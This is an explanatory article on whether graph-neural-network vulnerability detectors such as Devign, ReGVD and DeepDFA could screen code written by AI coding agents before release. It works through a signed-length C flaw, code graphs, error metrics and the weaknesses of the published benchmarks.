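# Can graph-based static vulnerability detectors screen code written by AI agents before release?

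## Vulnerable code, control-flow graphs and release checks

A static vulnerability detector is a program that examines source code without running it and reports parts that an attacker might be able to exploit. Some detectors turn each function into a graph, often one that includes the order in which statements can run, and use a trained neural network to label the graph vulnerable or safe. AI agents now write a growing share of new code, which raises the question of whether these detectors could screen it before release. A release check is an automatic test that code must pass before anyone merges or deploys it. With a detector as the release check, the project would merge or stop each change an agent submits depending on the detector's label.

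A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) contrasts this with older workflows in which a developer guides a model step by step. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes one example, GitHub's Copilot agent. A maintainer assigns the agent an issue (a written request for a fix or feature), and the agent implements the request and opens a pull request (a proposed change awaiting a decision to merge).

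Coding agents open many pull requests, and projects merge them quickly. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents across 116,211 GitHub repositories. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and colleagues, 2026) compares merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. The agent-supported ones were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines against 52, yet they took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, against 9.7 for human ones. Most of those repositories are small and young, so the figures may not carry over to critical software. But *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also describes developers reviewing agents' changes less and less, and cites Google's figure that agents generate 75% of its new code.

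### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

The CVE Program gives public identifiers to security flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness is a general type of mistake, and the MITRE Corporation keeps the standard catalogue of these types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records, each for a specific flaw in a specific product.

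In 2002 the developers of the FreeBSD operating system announced a flaw in several system calls and credited Silvio Cesare with reporting it. The calls assumed an argument was positive but handled it as a signed integer, which can be negative. According to FreeBSD's *Boundary checking errors involving signed integers* (2002), a program could pass a large negative number, get past the bounds check and receive a large portion of the kernel's memory, which might include a typed password. The public database GCVE (2002) lists the flaw as CVE-2002-0973. MITRE classifies this type of mistake as *CWE-839*, in which code checks a value against a maximum but not a minimum.

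The CVE Program's rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. So a flaw that a check stops before release will normally have no CVE record. CVE counts can therefore help measure how many flaws the check missed, but not how many it caught.

### A signed length in C

The same mistake fits into a few lines of C:

```c
int copy_in(char *dst, const char *src, int n, int cap)
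{
    if (n > cap)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, src, n);
    return 0;
}
```

The function should copy `n` bytes from `src` into `dst`, a buffer with room for `cap` bytes, and return an error if `n` is too large. Suppose `cap` is 512 and an attacker manages to supply −1 for `n`. Since −1 is not greater than 512, the function goes on to `memcpy`, the library routine that copies memory. That routine takes its length as a `size_t`, an unsigned type with no negative values, so C has to convert −1 first. The C standard, which the Software Engineering Institute quotes in SEI's *Ensure that integer conversions do not result in lost or misinterpreted data*, prescribes adding one more than the type's maximum until the result fits. With a 64-bit `size_t` this gives

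−1 + 2^64 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,615

and `memcpy` sets about writing that many bytes into a buffer of 512. MITRE's *CWE-195*, the entry for the conversion half of the mistake, has a nearly identical function among its examples.

This happens only if both `n` and `cap` are signed. When C compares an `int` with a `size_t`, it normally converts the signed value to unsigned first, following rules that SEI's *Understand integer conversion rules* calls the usual arithmetic conversions. If either `n` or `cap` had been a `size_t`, the −1 would have become a very large number before the test instead of after it, and the function would have returned its error.

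The repaired version changes only the first line:

```c
int copy_in(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n, size_t cap)
```

MITRE lists this remedy first under CWE-839. The other keeps the signed types and adds a check for negative values, such as `if (n < 0) return -1;` at the top.

A machine could catch the original flaw through dynamic analysis, which means running a program and observing what it does. Here, a tester would call `copy_in` with −1 and see it crash. Sun and colleagues used this method to test code written by agents. They asked agents to fill in missing code in five real C and C++ projects, at places where earlier versions had a known memory-safety flaw, then built each result and ran an exploit against it. Agents on current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, still wrote vulnerable code in some tasks. A successful exploit proves the flaw is there, but code may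 still be unsafe if the exploit fails. Such a test is one kind of security oracle, an independent way to decide whether code is insecure.

Sun and colleagues had an exploit ready for every task because they chose places with known flaws, but a release check has to assess new changes written by an agent, for which nobody has an exploit. Static analysis is appealing here mainly because it needs neither an exploit nor a running program.

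### Three graphs of one function

Parsing `copy_in` produces an abstract syntax tree (AST), which records how the pieces of code nest, from whole blocks down to single tokens. The top node represents the function, and its children are four parameter declarations and the body. The declaration of `n` has two leaves, the type `int` and the name `n`. In the body, the `if` node has two children, a "greater than" node and the `return -1`. The leaves of the "greater than" node are `n` and `cap`. The call to `memcpy` has its three arguments as leaves, and a final node holds `return 0`.

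The nodes of a control-flow graph (CFG) are statements and conditions, and its edges show which can run next. The CFG for `copy_in` has six nodes and six edges. Control passes from the entry to the condition `n > cap`. If the condition is true, control passes to `return -1` and then to the exit. If it is false, control passes to `memcpy`, then `return 0`, then the exit.

A data-flow graph links the places where a variable gets its value to the places where the function uses it. The incoming value of `n` has edges to the condition and to `memcpy`. The value of `cap` goes only to the condition, and `dst` and `src` go to `memcpy`. An analyst looking for ways to attack the code would start from this graph because it connects the untrusted number `n` to the dangerous `memcpy` call. However, the graph doesn't show which statement runs first.

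Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, combined these views in a code property graph. It takes its nodes from the AST and adds the edges of the CFG and of a dependence graph, which records data flow and the conditions that decide whether a statement runs. Each statement's node therefore links syntax, execution order and data. They argued that describing most flaws requires this combination because the AST contains types, the CFG shows the order of check and use, and data dependencies show what an attacker can influence. When they sorted the 88 vulnerabilities reported for the Linux kernel in 2012 into twelve types, the AST alone was enough to describe only one type, insecure arguments. Describing integer type issues, which include the flaw in `copy_in`, required all three graphs.

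The repaired function's CFG has the same six nodes and six edges, and the text of every statement and condition is the same. The data-flow edges are also unchanged. The repair only replaces `int` with `size_t` in two AST nodes. Joern's *Code Property Graph*, the current form of the design, stores such facts as node attributes, with a function's signature on its node and a local variable's type on its node. A detector that compared only the shapes of graphs could not tell the two versions apart, however well it was trained.

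The other fix, adding `if (n < 0) return -1;`, gives the CFG a new condition and a new return. Two fixes for the same flaw can therefore differ in whether they change the control flow.

### Hand-written rules and learned labels

Conventional static analysis, as MITRE describes it, builds a model of a program's data flow and control flow, then searches it for patterns that connect a source of input with a sensitive operation. In rule-based analyzers such as CodeQL, Semgrep, Bandit and the system built by Yamaguchi and colleagues, people write the patterns. One of the Yamaguchi system's queries looks for `memcpy` calls whose length comes from a user through the kernel function `get_user`, with no comparison on that variable in between. Importing the kernel's 1.3 million lines took 110 minutes on a laptop, and the queries took under 40 seconds. The researchers found 18 previously unreported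 flaws.

Yet that query would miss `copy_in` even if `get_user` supplied `n`, because any comparison on `n` satisfies the rule, even the wrong one, `n > cap`. Signed lengths need a separate rule, which toolmakers have written. SEI lists more than a dozen products that check for bad integer conversions, several of them only in part.

A graph-learning detector replaces such rules with a graph neural network (GNN) trained to label a function vulnerable or safe from a graph of its code. *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations* (Mitra, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the general scheme. Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its contents. In every round, the network updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours, so after several rounds the vector for `memcpy` also reflects the condition before it. A classifier then turns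 all the nodes' vectors into one label for the graph. Training adjusts the network so that its labels match, as closely as possible, the labels people have already given to a set of functions. Devign, from 2019, and the later ReGVD both work this way.

Most of the evidence on AI-written code concerns rule-based analyzers, not GNNs. *PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024), for instance, gave 50 programming requests to four language models of the time and ran the rule-based tools Bandit and SpotBugs on the answers. For three of the models, at most 40% of the programs had no reported weaknesses. This is evidence about the models to the extent that the tools are reliable, but not about how a GNN would have labelled the same programs. There is little reason to expect the two kinds of detector to fail on the same code, because a rule-based analyzer misses a flaw when nobody has written the right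 rule, whereas a trained network may miss it because the training functions included nothing similar or because it learned the wrong features from them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector labels 100 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. The numbers are invented:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Passed | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

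The base rate is the share of all functions that are vulnerable before any check, here 10%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, 8 of 10 or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, 8 of 26 or about 31%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe functions that the detector flags, 18 of 90 or 20%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

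F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 44% here.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 80% in this table. It is a poor measure when vulnerable functions are rare, since a program that passed every function would score 90%. In *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019), the rule-based analyzer Cppcheck reached an accuracy of 85% but an F1 of 2% on a test set with one vulnerable function in ten.

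Precision also depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

If only one function in a hundred is vulnerable, the same detector's precision falls from 31% to about 4%, so roughly 25 of every 26 flags are false. A published precision figure therefore means little for a project with a different share of vulnerable functions.

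### What a release check needs

Yamaguchi and colleagues meant their queries to assist a human analyst, so finding 18 new kernel flaws was a success even if the queries missed many others. When they miss a flaw, the analyst is no worse off than with no tool. Misses matter more in a release check because the code it passes goes into the product, and if merges are as quick as those in the Java repositories, people may not review it carefully afterwards. In that case, a recall of 80% means that one in five vulnerable functions ships. A pass may even do harm if people take it as a reason not to look.

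False alarms also matter more in a release check, because the detector labels single functions while the project has to decide about whole changes. If a change touches k safe functions, each with a false-alarm rate of f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For a change that touches five safe functions, that chance is 67% at a false-alarm rate of 20% and almost 10% at a rate of 2%. Independence is a rough assumption, since functions in one change tend to resemble each other, but a rate that an analyst would tolerate on single functions can still make a release check unusable. People who see mostly false alarms will probably learn to override the check.

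Low error rates are also of little use if they were measured on code unlike the code being screened. Zhou and colleagues took their functions from four C projects (the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg), and an agent may submit code in another language, for another purpose and with other coding habits. This difference between a detector's training data and the code it screens is called distribution shift. It can lower recall without anyone noticing, because the missed flaws go unseen. To measure recall on agents' code, a tester needs a security oracle. If a rule-based analyzer supplies the labels instead, the test measures how well the detector agrees with the analyzer, and any flaw that both miss counts as a correct pass.

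## How Devign and ReGVD reach a verdict

Devign and ReGVD each take one function and return the probability that it is vulnerable. Both are graph neural networks (GNNs), in which neighbouring nodes exchange vectors and a later step merges all the nodes' vectors into one. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls these two steps message passing and the readout. The detectors differ most in the graph they start with. A parser produces Devign's graph, which includes control flow. ReGVD's graph only records which tokens are close together in the text.

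### Devign's graph

Zhou and colleagues run each function through Joern, which parses it into an AST and a CFG. The AST's nodes become the nodes of Devign's graph. Each has two attributes, the code it covers and its type, such as parameter, condition or assignment. To turn each node's code into 100 numbers, they use word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that usually surround it, and train it on all the projects' source files. They then append the node's type to these numbers as a numerical code, which gives the node's starting vector, x.

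Six types of edge then connect these shared nodes. Syntax edges follow the tree and control-flow edges follow the CFG. Token-order edges link each leaf of the tree to the next, so the graph also keeps the order of the text. In the original data-flow graph, each edge carries the name of its variable. Treating every name as a separate type would have produced far too many types, so Zhou and colleagues replaced these edges with three types that ignore names. A last-read edge links a use of a variable to the previous place where the function read it. A last-write edge links the use to the place where the variable last got a value. A computed-from edge links the left side of an assignment to the variables on the right.

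In `copy_in`, the function with the signed length, the `n` in the `memcpy` call has a last-read edge to the `n` in the condition. Both uses have a last-write edge to the parameter `n`, if receiving an argument counts as a write. The function has no computed-from edges because it contains no assignments.

The `size_t` repair doesn't change any of these edges, so Devign can tell the two versions apart only by their starting vectors. These differ at the leaves for the types of `n` and `cap`, and at the nodes above them whose text includes those types. The difference may be small, because Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, and both type names usually come just before a variable.

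### Six rounds of messages

Each node's starting vector goes into a longer state vector h of 200 numbers, with zeros in the unused places. In every round, node j receives a message for each type of edge p:

a(j, p) = Σ (W_p · h(i) + b), summed over all nodes i with a type-p edge to j

W_p is a 200 × 200 matrix of weights and b is a constant vector, and training adjusts both. Since every type of edge has its own matrix, the network can treat a message from the preceding statement differently from one that comes from a neighbouring token. Devign then adds up the messages and updates the node:

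a(j) = a(j, 1) + … + a(j, 6)

new h(j) = GRU(old h(j), a(j))

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides how far a new message changes an existing state. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *ReGVD*, write the unit out in full, since their detector can use it too. From the message and the old state it computes a candidate state c and a gate z, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. It then mixes old and new:

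new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × c

With a state entry of 0.2, a candidate value of 0.8 and a gate value of 0.25, the new entry is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The gate depends on the message, so after training some messages can change a node a lot and others hardly at all.

The number of rounds matters because information moves only one edge per round. In `copy_in`, the crucial fact that `n` is an `int` starts in one leaf of the parameter list. If messages can cross an edge in both directions, as they do in many GNNs, the first round carries this information along a token-order edge to the parameter name `n` next to it. The second round carries it along last-write edges to the two later uses of `n`, and the third carries it up the tree to the "greater than" node and the `memcpy` call. From then on, the vector for `memcpy` can depend on the type of its length argument, but whether it does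 so usefully depends on the trained weights.

With fewer types of edge, information from `int` takes more rounds to reach the `memcpy` call or never reaches it. With syntax edges alone, it takes four rounds, passing through the parameter, the function and the body. With token-order edges alone, it takes seven rounds to reach even the first argument of `memcpy`, and Devign runs only six. With control-flow edges alone, it can't leave `int`, because the edges in the six-node CFG connect only statements, conditions, the entry and the exit, and `int` is a leaf.

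FFmpeg, one of the four projects in Devign's data, once had a flaw much like the one in `copy_in`. Chu and colleagues trace CVE-2016-10190 to code that read a chunk size from a web server's response without checking for negative values. A later line took the minimum of that size and another number, which could give a negative length and make the program write outside a heap buffer. They use this case to illustrate a method that explains a detector's label by finding the fewest edges whose removal would change it from "vulnerable" to "safe". In their illustration, it is enough to remove the data-flow edge from the line that reads the size to the line that takes the minimum, so a detector that relied on that edge would have found the actual cause.

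### From node vectors to a probability

After six rounds Devign has a final vector for every node and needs a single number. A simple readout would pass each node's vectors through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary neural network, and add up the results:

ỹ = sigmoid( Σ MLP([h(j), x(j)]) ), summed over all nodes j

Here [h, x] means the two vectors joined end to end, and sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues argued that a flat sum like this makes whole graphs harder to classify, and designed the Conv module to replace it.

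The module works on two tables with one row per node. One table holds the final vectors and the other holds the final and starting vectors side by side. Each goes through two convolution layers, which slide a small filter along the table and combine neighbouring entries. After each layer comes max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group. Call the results Y (from the final vectors) and Z (from both). Then

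ỹ = sigmoid( average( MLP(Z) × MLP(Y) ) )

where × multiplies entry by entry. If the average for `copy_in` came to 0.4, the probability would be 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60, and with a cut-off of one half Devign would label the function vulnerable. An average of −0.4 would give 0.40 and the label "safe".

Unlike a sum, a convolution can change when the nodes are reordered, so the Conv module depends on the parser listing the nodes of similar functions in a similar order. Devign's output also applies to the whole function and doesn't identify a line or a type of weakness, so a developer whose change Devign stopped would have to work out alone that the type of `n` was the problem.

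### Labels from commit histories

Training needs functions with known labels. Zhou and colleagues searched the histories of their four C projects and found 48,687 commits (recorded changes to the code) whose messages contained security-related words such as "DoS" or "injection". Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting the commits in two rounds, and judged that 23,355 fixed a vulnerability and 25,332 did not. The dataset contains functions as they were before these commits changed them, labeled "vulnerable" if the commit fixed a vulnerability and "safe" if it did not. This produced 58,965 graphs, 27,652 labeled vulnerable and 31,313 labeled safe.

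So the researchers labelled commits, and each function changed in a commit received that commit's label. Suppose a project repaired `copy_in` and, in the same commit, edited three functions that call it so that they pass a `size_t`. All four would be labelled vulnerable, although only one had the flaw. This seems to have happened often. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports a manual check of 50 "vulnerable" functions from the public part of the data, in which only 24% of the labels were correct. The safe functions are not a representative sample of ordinary code, because they too come from commits with security words in their messages.

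During training, the network assigns each function a probability of being vulnerable, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the correct label). A vulnerable function assigned 0.60 adds 0.51 to the sum before averaging, and one assigned 0.10 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the cross-entropy the most. If a label is wrong, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

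Before training, Zhou and colleagues removed functions for which Joern produced no AST or CFG, or an obviously faulty one. To save computing time, they also removed functions with more than 500 nodes, which were 15% of the data. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, includes 27,318 of their publicly released functions from QEMU and FFmpeg, whereas Devign's own data has 22,361 graphs from those two projects. If the public set predates the removals, roughly 18% of the functions were dropped.

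Leaving out long functions is a reasonable way to save resources when building a research dataset, but a release check can't drop the functions it fails to handle. The project would have to either merge them all unexamined or block them all, and published accuracy figures would not apply in either case. Human reviewers would also probably want help most with long functions.

### Scores by type of edge

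Zhou and colleagues trained Devign on 75% of the functions, chosen at random, and kept 25% for validation. They also trained versions with one type of edge each, and repeated everything with the flat sum in place of the Conv module. These were the results for the four projects combined, in percent:

| Edges in the graph | Accuracy, flat sum | Accuracy, Conv module | F1, Conv module |
|---|---|---|---|
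| Syntax | 67.74 | 69.21 | 69.99 |
| Control flow | 70.62 | 71.32 | 71.27 |
| Token order | 70.43 | 70.82 | 68.45 |
| Last read | 66.74 | 71.49 | 70.92 |
| Last write | 63.05 | 71.41 | 71.14 |
| Computed from | 65.52 | 69.88 | 70.21 |
| All six types | 70.35 | 72.26 | 73.26 |

With the Conv module, the full graph was the most accurate, but only by 0.9 points over control flow alone and 1.4 points over token order alone, which needs no analysis beyond the parse. With the flat sum, control flow alone and token order alone both did slightly better than the full graph. The ranking also changes between projects. On the Linux kernel, syntax edges alone reached 80.24%, against 79.58% for the full graph.

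Gaps this small are hard to interpret. A quarter of the data is about 14,700 functions, so sampling alone gives an accuracy near 72% a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Results also usually vary between training runs of the same network, but Zhou and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no range. They describe no third set of functions, so the scores probably come from the same validation functions that determined when training stopped, which tends to inflate scores.

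Every row in the table also uses all the AST nodes, with their code and types, so "control flow alone" means control-flow edges between nodes that already contain the function's text. No row shows a graph without edges. The closest comparison is a bidirectional LSTM with attention that Zhou and colleagues trained on the plain sequence of tokens. It scored 69.57%, slightly more than Devign with syntax edges alone and 2.7 points less than the full Devign. This suggests that Devign learned mostly from the function's text and that the edges improved its score a little.

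Some scores partly reflect the proportion of vulnerable functions in the data. On the combined data, labeling every function safe would give an accuracy of 53.1%, and labeling every function vulnerable would give an F1 of 63.8%. Devign's best F1 was 84.97%, on Linux. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's good coding style, but 68% of the Linux functions are labeled vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 80.6%. When they reduced the vulnerable share to 10%, Devign's F1 on the combined data fell to 27%.

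The Devign paper also tests the detector on recent vulnerabilities, using 112 vulnerable functions taken from the commits that fixed the flaws in each project's ten latest CVE records. Devign flagged 83 of them, or 74.11%. The paper reports this as accuracy, but it is recall, because every function in the test was vulnerable. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test can't measure false alarms. At this rate, a release check would miss about one vulnerable function in four, even in projects whose code the detector was trained on.

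### ReGVD's graph of neighbouring tokens

Nguyen and colleagues objected to Devign mainly because it relies on a parser, and no parser handles every codebase without errors. Their detector, ReGVD, is a GNN that needs no parser. It treats a function as a sequence of tokens, slides a fixed-length window along the sequence, and puts an edge between any two tokens that fall within the same window. Its graph has no syntax, control-flow or data-flow edges.

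Take the six tokens of the condition in `copy_in`:

`if` `(` `n` `>` `cap` `)`

A window of three tokens has four positions here, and each token gets an edge to the next two. This gives five edges between adjacent tokens (`if`–`(`, `(`–`n`, `n`–`>`, `>`–`cap` and `cap`–`)`) and four between tokens two apart (`if`–`n`, `(`–`>`, `n`–`cap` and `>`–`)`). The edges have no direction, and the graph doesn't show that the condition has two outcomes, one of which skips the copy.

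Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of forming the nodes. In the index version, every position in the text is a node. In the unique-token version, all occurrences of a token share one node. If words and symbols count as tokens, `copy_in` has 42 of them, 22 of which are different. With a window of three, the index graph has 42 nodes and 81 edges, and the unique-token graph has 22 nodes and 66 edges. (ReGVD's real tokenizer splits rarer names into pieces, so its graphs are larger.)

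The unique-token version gives a crude substitute for data flow because it uses one node for `n` in the parameter list, the condition and the call. But brackets and commas are shared nodes too. `int` and `memcpy` are only two steps apart in this graph, and the only path that short goes through `(`, which has nothing to do with the length of the copy.

The unique-token graph largely leaves out control flow. Moving the call to `memcpy` above the condition, so that the function copied before it checked, would be a serious mistake even with unsigned types. This would change three of the six edges in the CFG. In the unique-token graph, the nodes would stay the same and only three of the 66 edges would change, all at the boundaries between statements. A network might learn to detect this difference, but the graph does little to highlight it.

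ReGVD can build a graph for any text, in any programming language, whether or not it compiles. That makes it easier to run on an agent's code than Devign, but its published results come from C functions in two projects. Long functions are also a problem, because the training command in Nguyen's code repository for the project, *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, limits the input to 400 tokens.

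### Residual layers and pooling

Each node in ReGVD starts with a vector from CodeBERT or its successor, GraphCodeBERT. CodeBERT is a language model trained on code in six languages, not including C. ReGVD uses only the model's token embedding layer, which assigns each token a fixed vector, so a token such as `n` starts with the same vector in every function.

ReGVD then runs two rounds of message passing. One option for this is the gated unit that Devign uses. The other is a graph convolutional network (GCN), in which each node takes a weighted sum over its neighbours:

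GNN(h)(v) = φ( Σ a(v, u) · W · h(u) ), summed over the neighbours u of v

W is again a trained matrix and φ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The weight a(v, u) is 1 / √(d(v) · d(u)), where d is a node's number of neighbours, so that tokens with many neighbours do not dominate. ReGVD adds the result to the old vector instead of replacing it:

new h(v) = old h(v) + GNN(h)(v)

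This addition is the residual connection. Suppose that, among the six tokens above, `n` starts at 1, every other token starts at 0, and W is 1. After one layer, `>` has 0.25, because both it and `n` have four neighbours, while `cap` and `(` have 0.29 and `if` has 0.35. The closing bracket stays at 0 because it has no edge to `n`. The residual connection keeps `n` at 1, which would otherwise drop to 0 because no node in ReGVD's graphs is its own neighbour. The connection also makes a network of several layers easier to train. It improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings that Nguyen and colleagues tested, by up to 2.05 points.

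In the readout, ReGVD first passes each node's final vector through a gate that can strengthen or weaken it. It then computes both the sum and the maximum of the nodes' vectors, entry by entry. If three nodes have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in some position, the sum is 1.2 and the maximum is 0.9. Fifty more nodes with 0.1 would raise the sum to 6.2 but leave the maximum at 0.9. The sum therefore reflects how much of a feature the whole function contains, while the maximum can reflect a single suspicious token even in a long function. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding the two vectors, multiplying them and placing them side by side. Multiplying worked best in six settings and adding in the other two. A last layer turns the combined vector into a probability for each label.

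### ReGVD on the CodeXGLUE test

ReGVD's scores come from the CodeXGLUE version of the Devign data, with its 27,318 functions from QEMU and FFmpeg. Coimbra, Reis and colleagues (2021), in *On using distributed representations of source code*, give the split of the test set, which has 1,255 vulnerable functions and 1,477 safe ones. Always answering "safe" would therefore score 54.1%. They also list the benchmark's leaderboard as it stood in 2021, together with their own result for code2vec, a small model that uses paths through the AST. With the figures from Nguyen and colleagues, the picture at the time was this:

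| Detector | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 54.1 |
| Devign as reimplemented for ReGVD, best of four versions | 61.31 |
| code2vec | 61.43 |
| CodeBERT | 62.08 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.30 |
| ReGVD, best of eight versions | 63.69 |
| C-BERT | 65.45 |
| CoTexT | 66.62 |

Nguyen and colleagues presented ReGVD's 63.69% as the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but two other pretrained models, C-BERT and CoTexT, already ranked above it on the 2021 leaderboard. ReGVD's lead over CodeBERT is 1.61 points, or 44 of the 2,732 test functions. That lead is for whichever of ReGVD's eight versions scored best on the test set, and the weakest scored 62.41%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the results support only the conclusion that ReGVD did about as well as CodeBERT with a much simpler use of the pretrained vectors.

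The benchmark ranks entries by accuracy alone, so its results don't include ReGVD's recall or precision. Coimbra and colleagues calculated both for code2vec, whose accuracy was about two points lower than ReGVD's. On data where nearly half the functions count as vulnerable, code2vec found 62% of the vulnerable functions, and 57.5% of its flags were correct.

The Devign baseline in the ReGVD comparison appears to be Devign's gated layers and Conv module on a graph without any control-flow edges. Zhou and colleagues never released their code, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote their own version of Devign, and they list its four results under the same two token graphs as ReGVD's. This version scores 2.20 points below a matching version of ReGVD that has no residual connection, and they attribute the gap to the readout. The low score is evidence against the Conv module on such graphs, but the comparison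 does not test control flow or show how Devign would have done with its own parsed graph.

### Changing only the edges

A clean test of control-flow edges would change only the edges and keep the nodes and their vectors fixed. *GraphPass* (2026) includes such a test for a different task, choosing optimisation steps for a compiler. It compares networks given the true CFG, no edges, or the same number of edges between random nodes. Random edges made both the attention-based network and the GCN worse. Removing the edges lowered the attention-based network's result by six points but raised the GCN's to 95.0%, the best in the paper. Some node features, such as the number of possible next blocks, were derived from the edges, so even the networks without edges had a summary of the control flow. Most of the advantage over a simple baseline came from processing each block of code separately and then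 taking the maximum, rather than from the connections between blocks.

The published ablations for vulnerability detection (tests that remove one component at a time) don't isolate the effect of each edge type. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) describes ReVeal, a detector that uses gated layers like Devign's. Bypassing those layers lowered its F1 on FFmpeg and QEMU functions, and 30 runs of each version showed that the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). This is good evidence that message passing helped, but ReVeal passes messages along several types of edge at once.

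In *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025), a detector that used only node content had an F1 of 27%. One that used only structural features, which cover both control flow and data flow, reached 41.4%. Labelling the edges by type raised this to 41.7%, and combining all the features gave 48.2%. *Detecting Code Vulnerabilities with Heterogeneous GNN Training* (2025) reports a drop of about 2% after removing two kinds of edge that link tokens to the next token and to their declarations. None of these results isolates the effect of control flow. Neither does the 0.9-point gap between Devign's full graph and its control-flow version, which measures what the other edges add to control flow.

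More recent work focuses on the vectors at the nodes rather than the edges. *PLMGH* (Kaouthar El Idrissi, Zulkoski and Hamdaqa, 2026) again uses the CodeXGLUE data and combines three language models for code with three types of GNN. The language models stayed fixed and only supplied vectors for the nodes of an AST. These hybrids consistently did better than GNNs without a language model, and the choice of language model affected the results more than the choice of GNN. The largest language model was not necessarily the best source of vectors.

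Researchers have continued to develop detectors with richer graphs, partly because they need little computing power. In *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that GNNs had fallen behind language models in accuracy. Their detector, VulGNN, applies six layers of message passing to code property graphs from Joern. It needs 449 MB of graphics memory, little enough for the modest machines many projects use for automated tests. They report that it performs almost as well as language models a hundred times its size. However, those are the models an earlier paper had tested on the same dataset, and they are far weaker than the models that write code today.

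## Detectors that compute along the control-flow graph

In Devign, control flow is one of six types of edge, and the network can learn to rely on the function's text instead. DeepDFA depends on control flow more directly, because its only edges are those of the control-flow graph. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (Steenhoek, Gao and Le, 2022) presents DeepDFA as a learned version of dataflow analysis, a family of methods that compilers use to work out which values can reach each point in a program.

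### Reaching definitions

A definition is a statement that gives a variable a value. It reaches a later statement if some path through the CFG connects the two and no statement on the way redefines the variable. Suppose `a` is an array of four elements:

```c
x = 0;
if (c)
    x = 5;
use(a[x]);
```

Both definitions reach the last line. The program reads `a[0]` if `c` is false, which is fine, but if `c` is true, it reads `a[5]`, past the end of the array.

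Reaching-definitions analysis finds this by computing two sets for every node v of the CFG:

IN[v] = union of OUT[u], over all nodes u that can run just before v

OUT[v] = GEN[v] ∪ (IN[v] − KILL[v])

IN[v] contains the definitions that may reach the start of v, and OUT[v] contains those that may reach its end. GEN[v] contains the definition that v makes, if any. KILL[v] contains all other definitions of the same variable, since v overwrites them.

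A bit vector can store each set, with one bit per definition. Here the first bit stands for `x = 0` and the second for `x = 5`, and a union is a bitwise OR. Every OUT set starts empty, and each round recomputes all of them from the previous round's values:

| Round | `x = 0` | `if (c)` | `x = 5` | `use(a[x])` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 10 | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 01 | 01 |
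| 3 | 10 | 10 | 01 | 11 |

In round 3, `x = 5` receives 10 from the condition, but this node kills the older definition, so its set stays at 01. The last node receives 10 along the false branch and 01 from the assignment, which gives 11. A fourth round changes nothing, so the analysis has reached a fixpoint and stops.

A hand-written rule can now report any array index that an out-of-range constant may reach. It would do so even if `c` could never be true, because the analysis follows every path in the graph, including those the program can't take.

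### How DeepDFA imitates the analysis

A neural network can't learn from these bit vectors directly, because the second bit means `x = 5` in this fragment and something else in every other function. Steenhoek and colleagues therefore describe each definition by four properties: the library or system function it calls, the type of the variable it sets, the constant it uses and the operator it uses. For each property they list the 1,000 most frequent values in the training data, and a definition gets a 1 at the position of its value. The statement `str = malloc(10 * argc)` becomes `malloc`, `char*`, `10` and `*`, while `x = 5` becomes `int` and `5`. The lists covered 79% of the definitions in the test data.

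DeepDFA then passes these vectors along the CFG in five rounds of message passing. In each round, a small network combines the vectors from the preceding nodes, which corresponds to the union. A gated recurrent unit, as in Devign, merges the result with the node's own state, which corresponds to GEN and KILL. After the last round, DeepDFA pools all the nodes and labels the function. The network is trained only on "vulnerable" or "safe" labels, so it doesn't have to compute reaching definitions. The hope is that it will learn something similar, handle pointers and library calls better, and remove the need to write a rule for each flaw.

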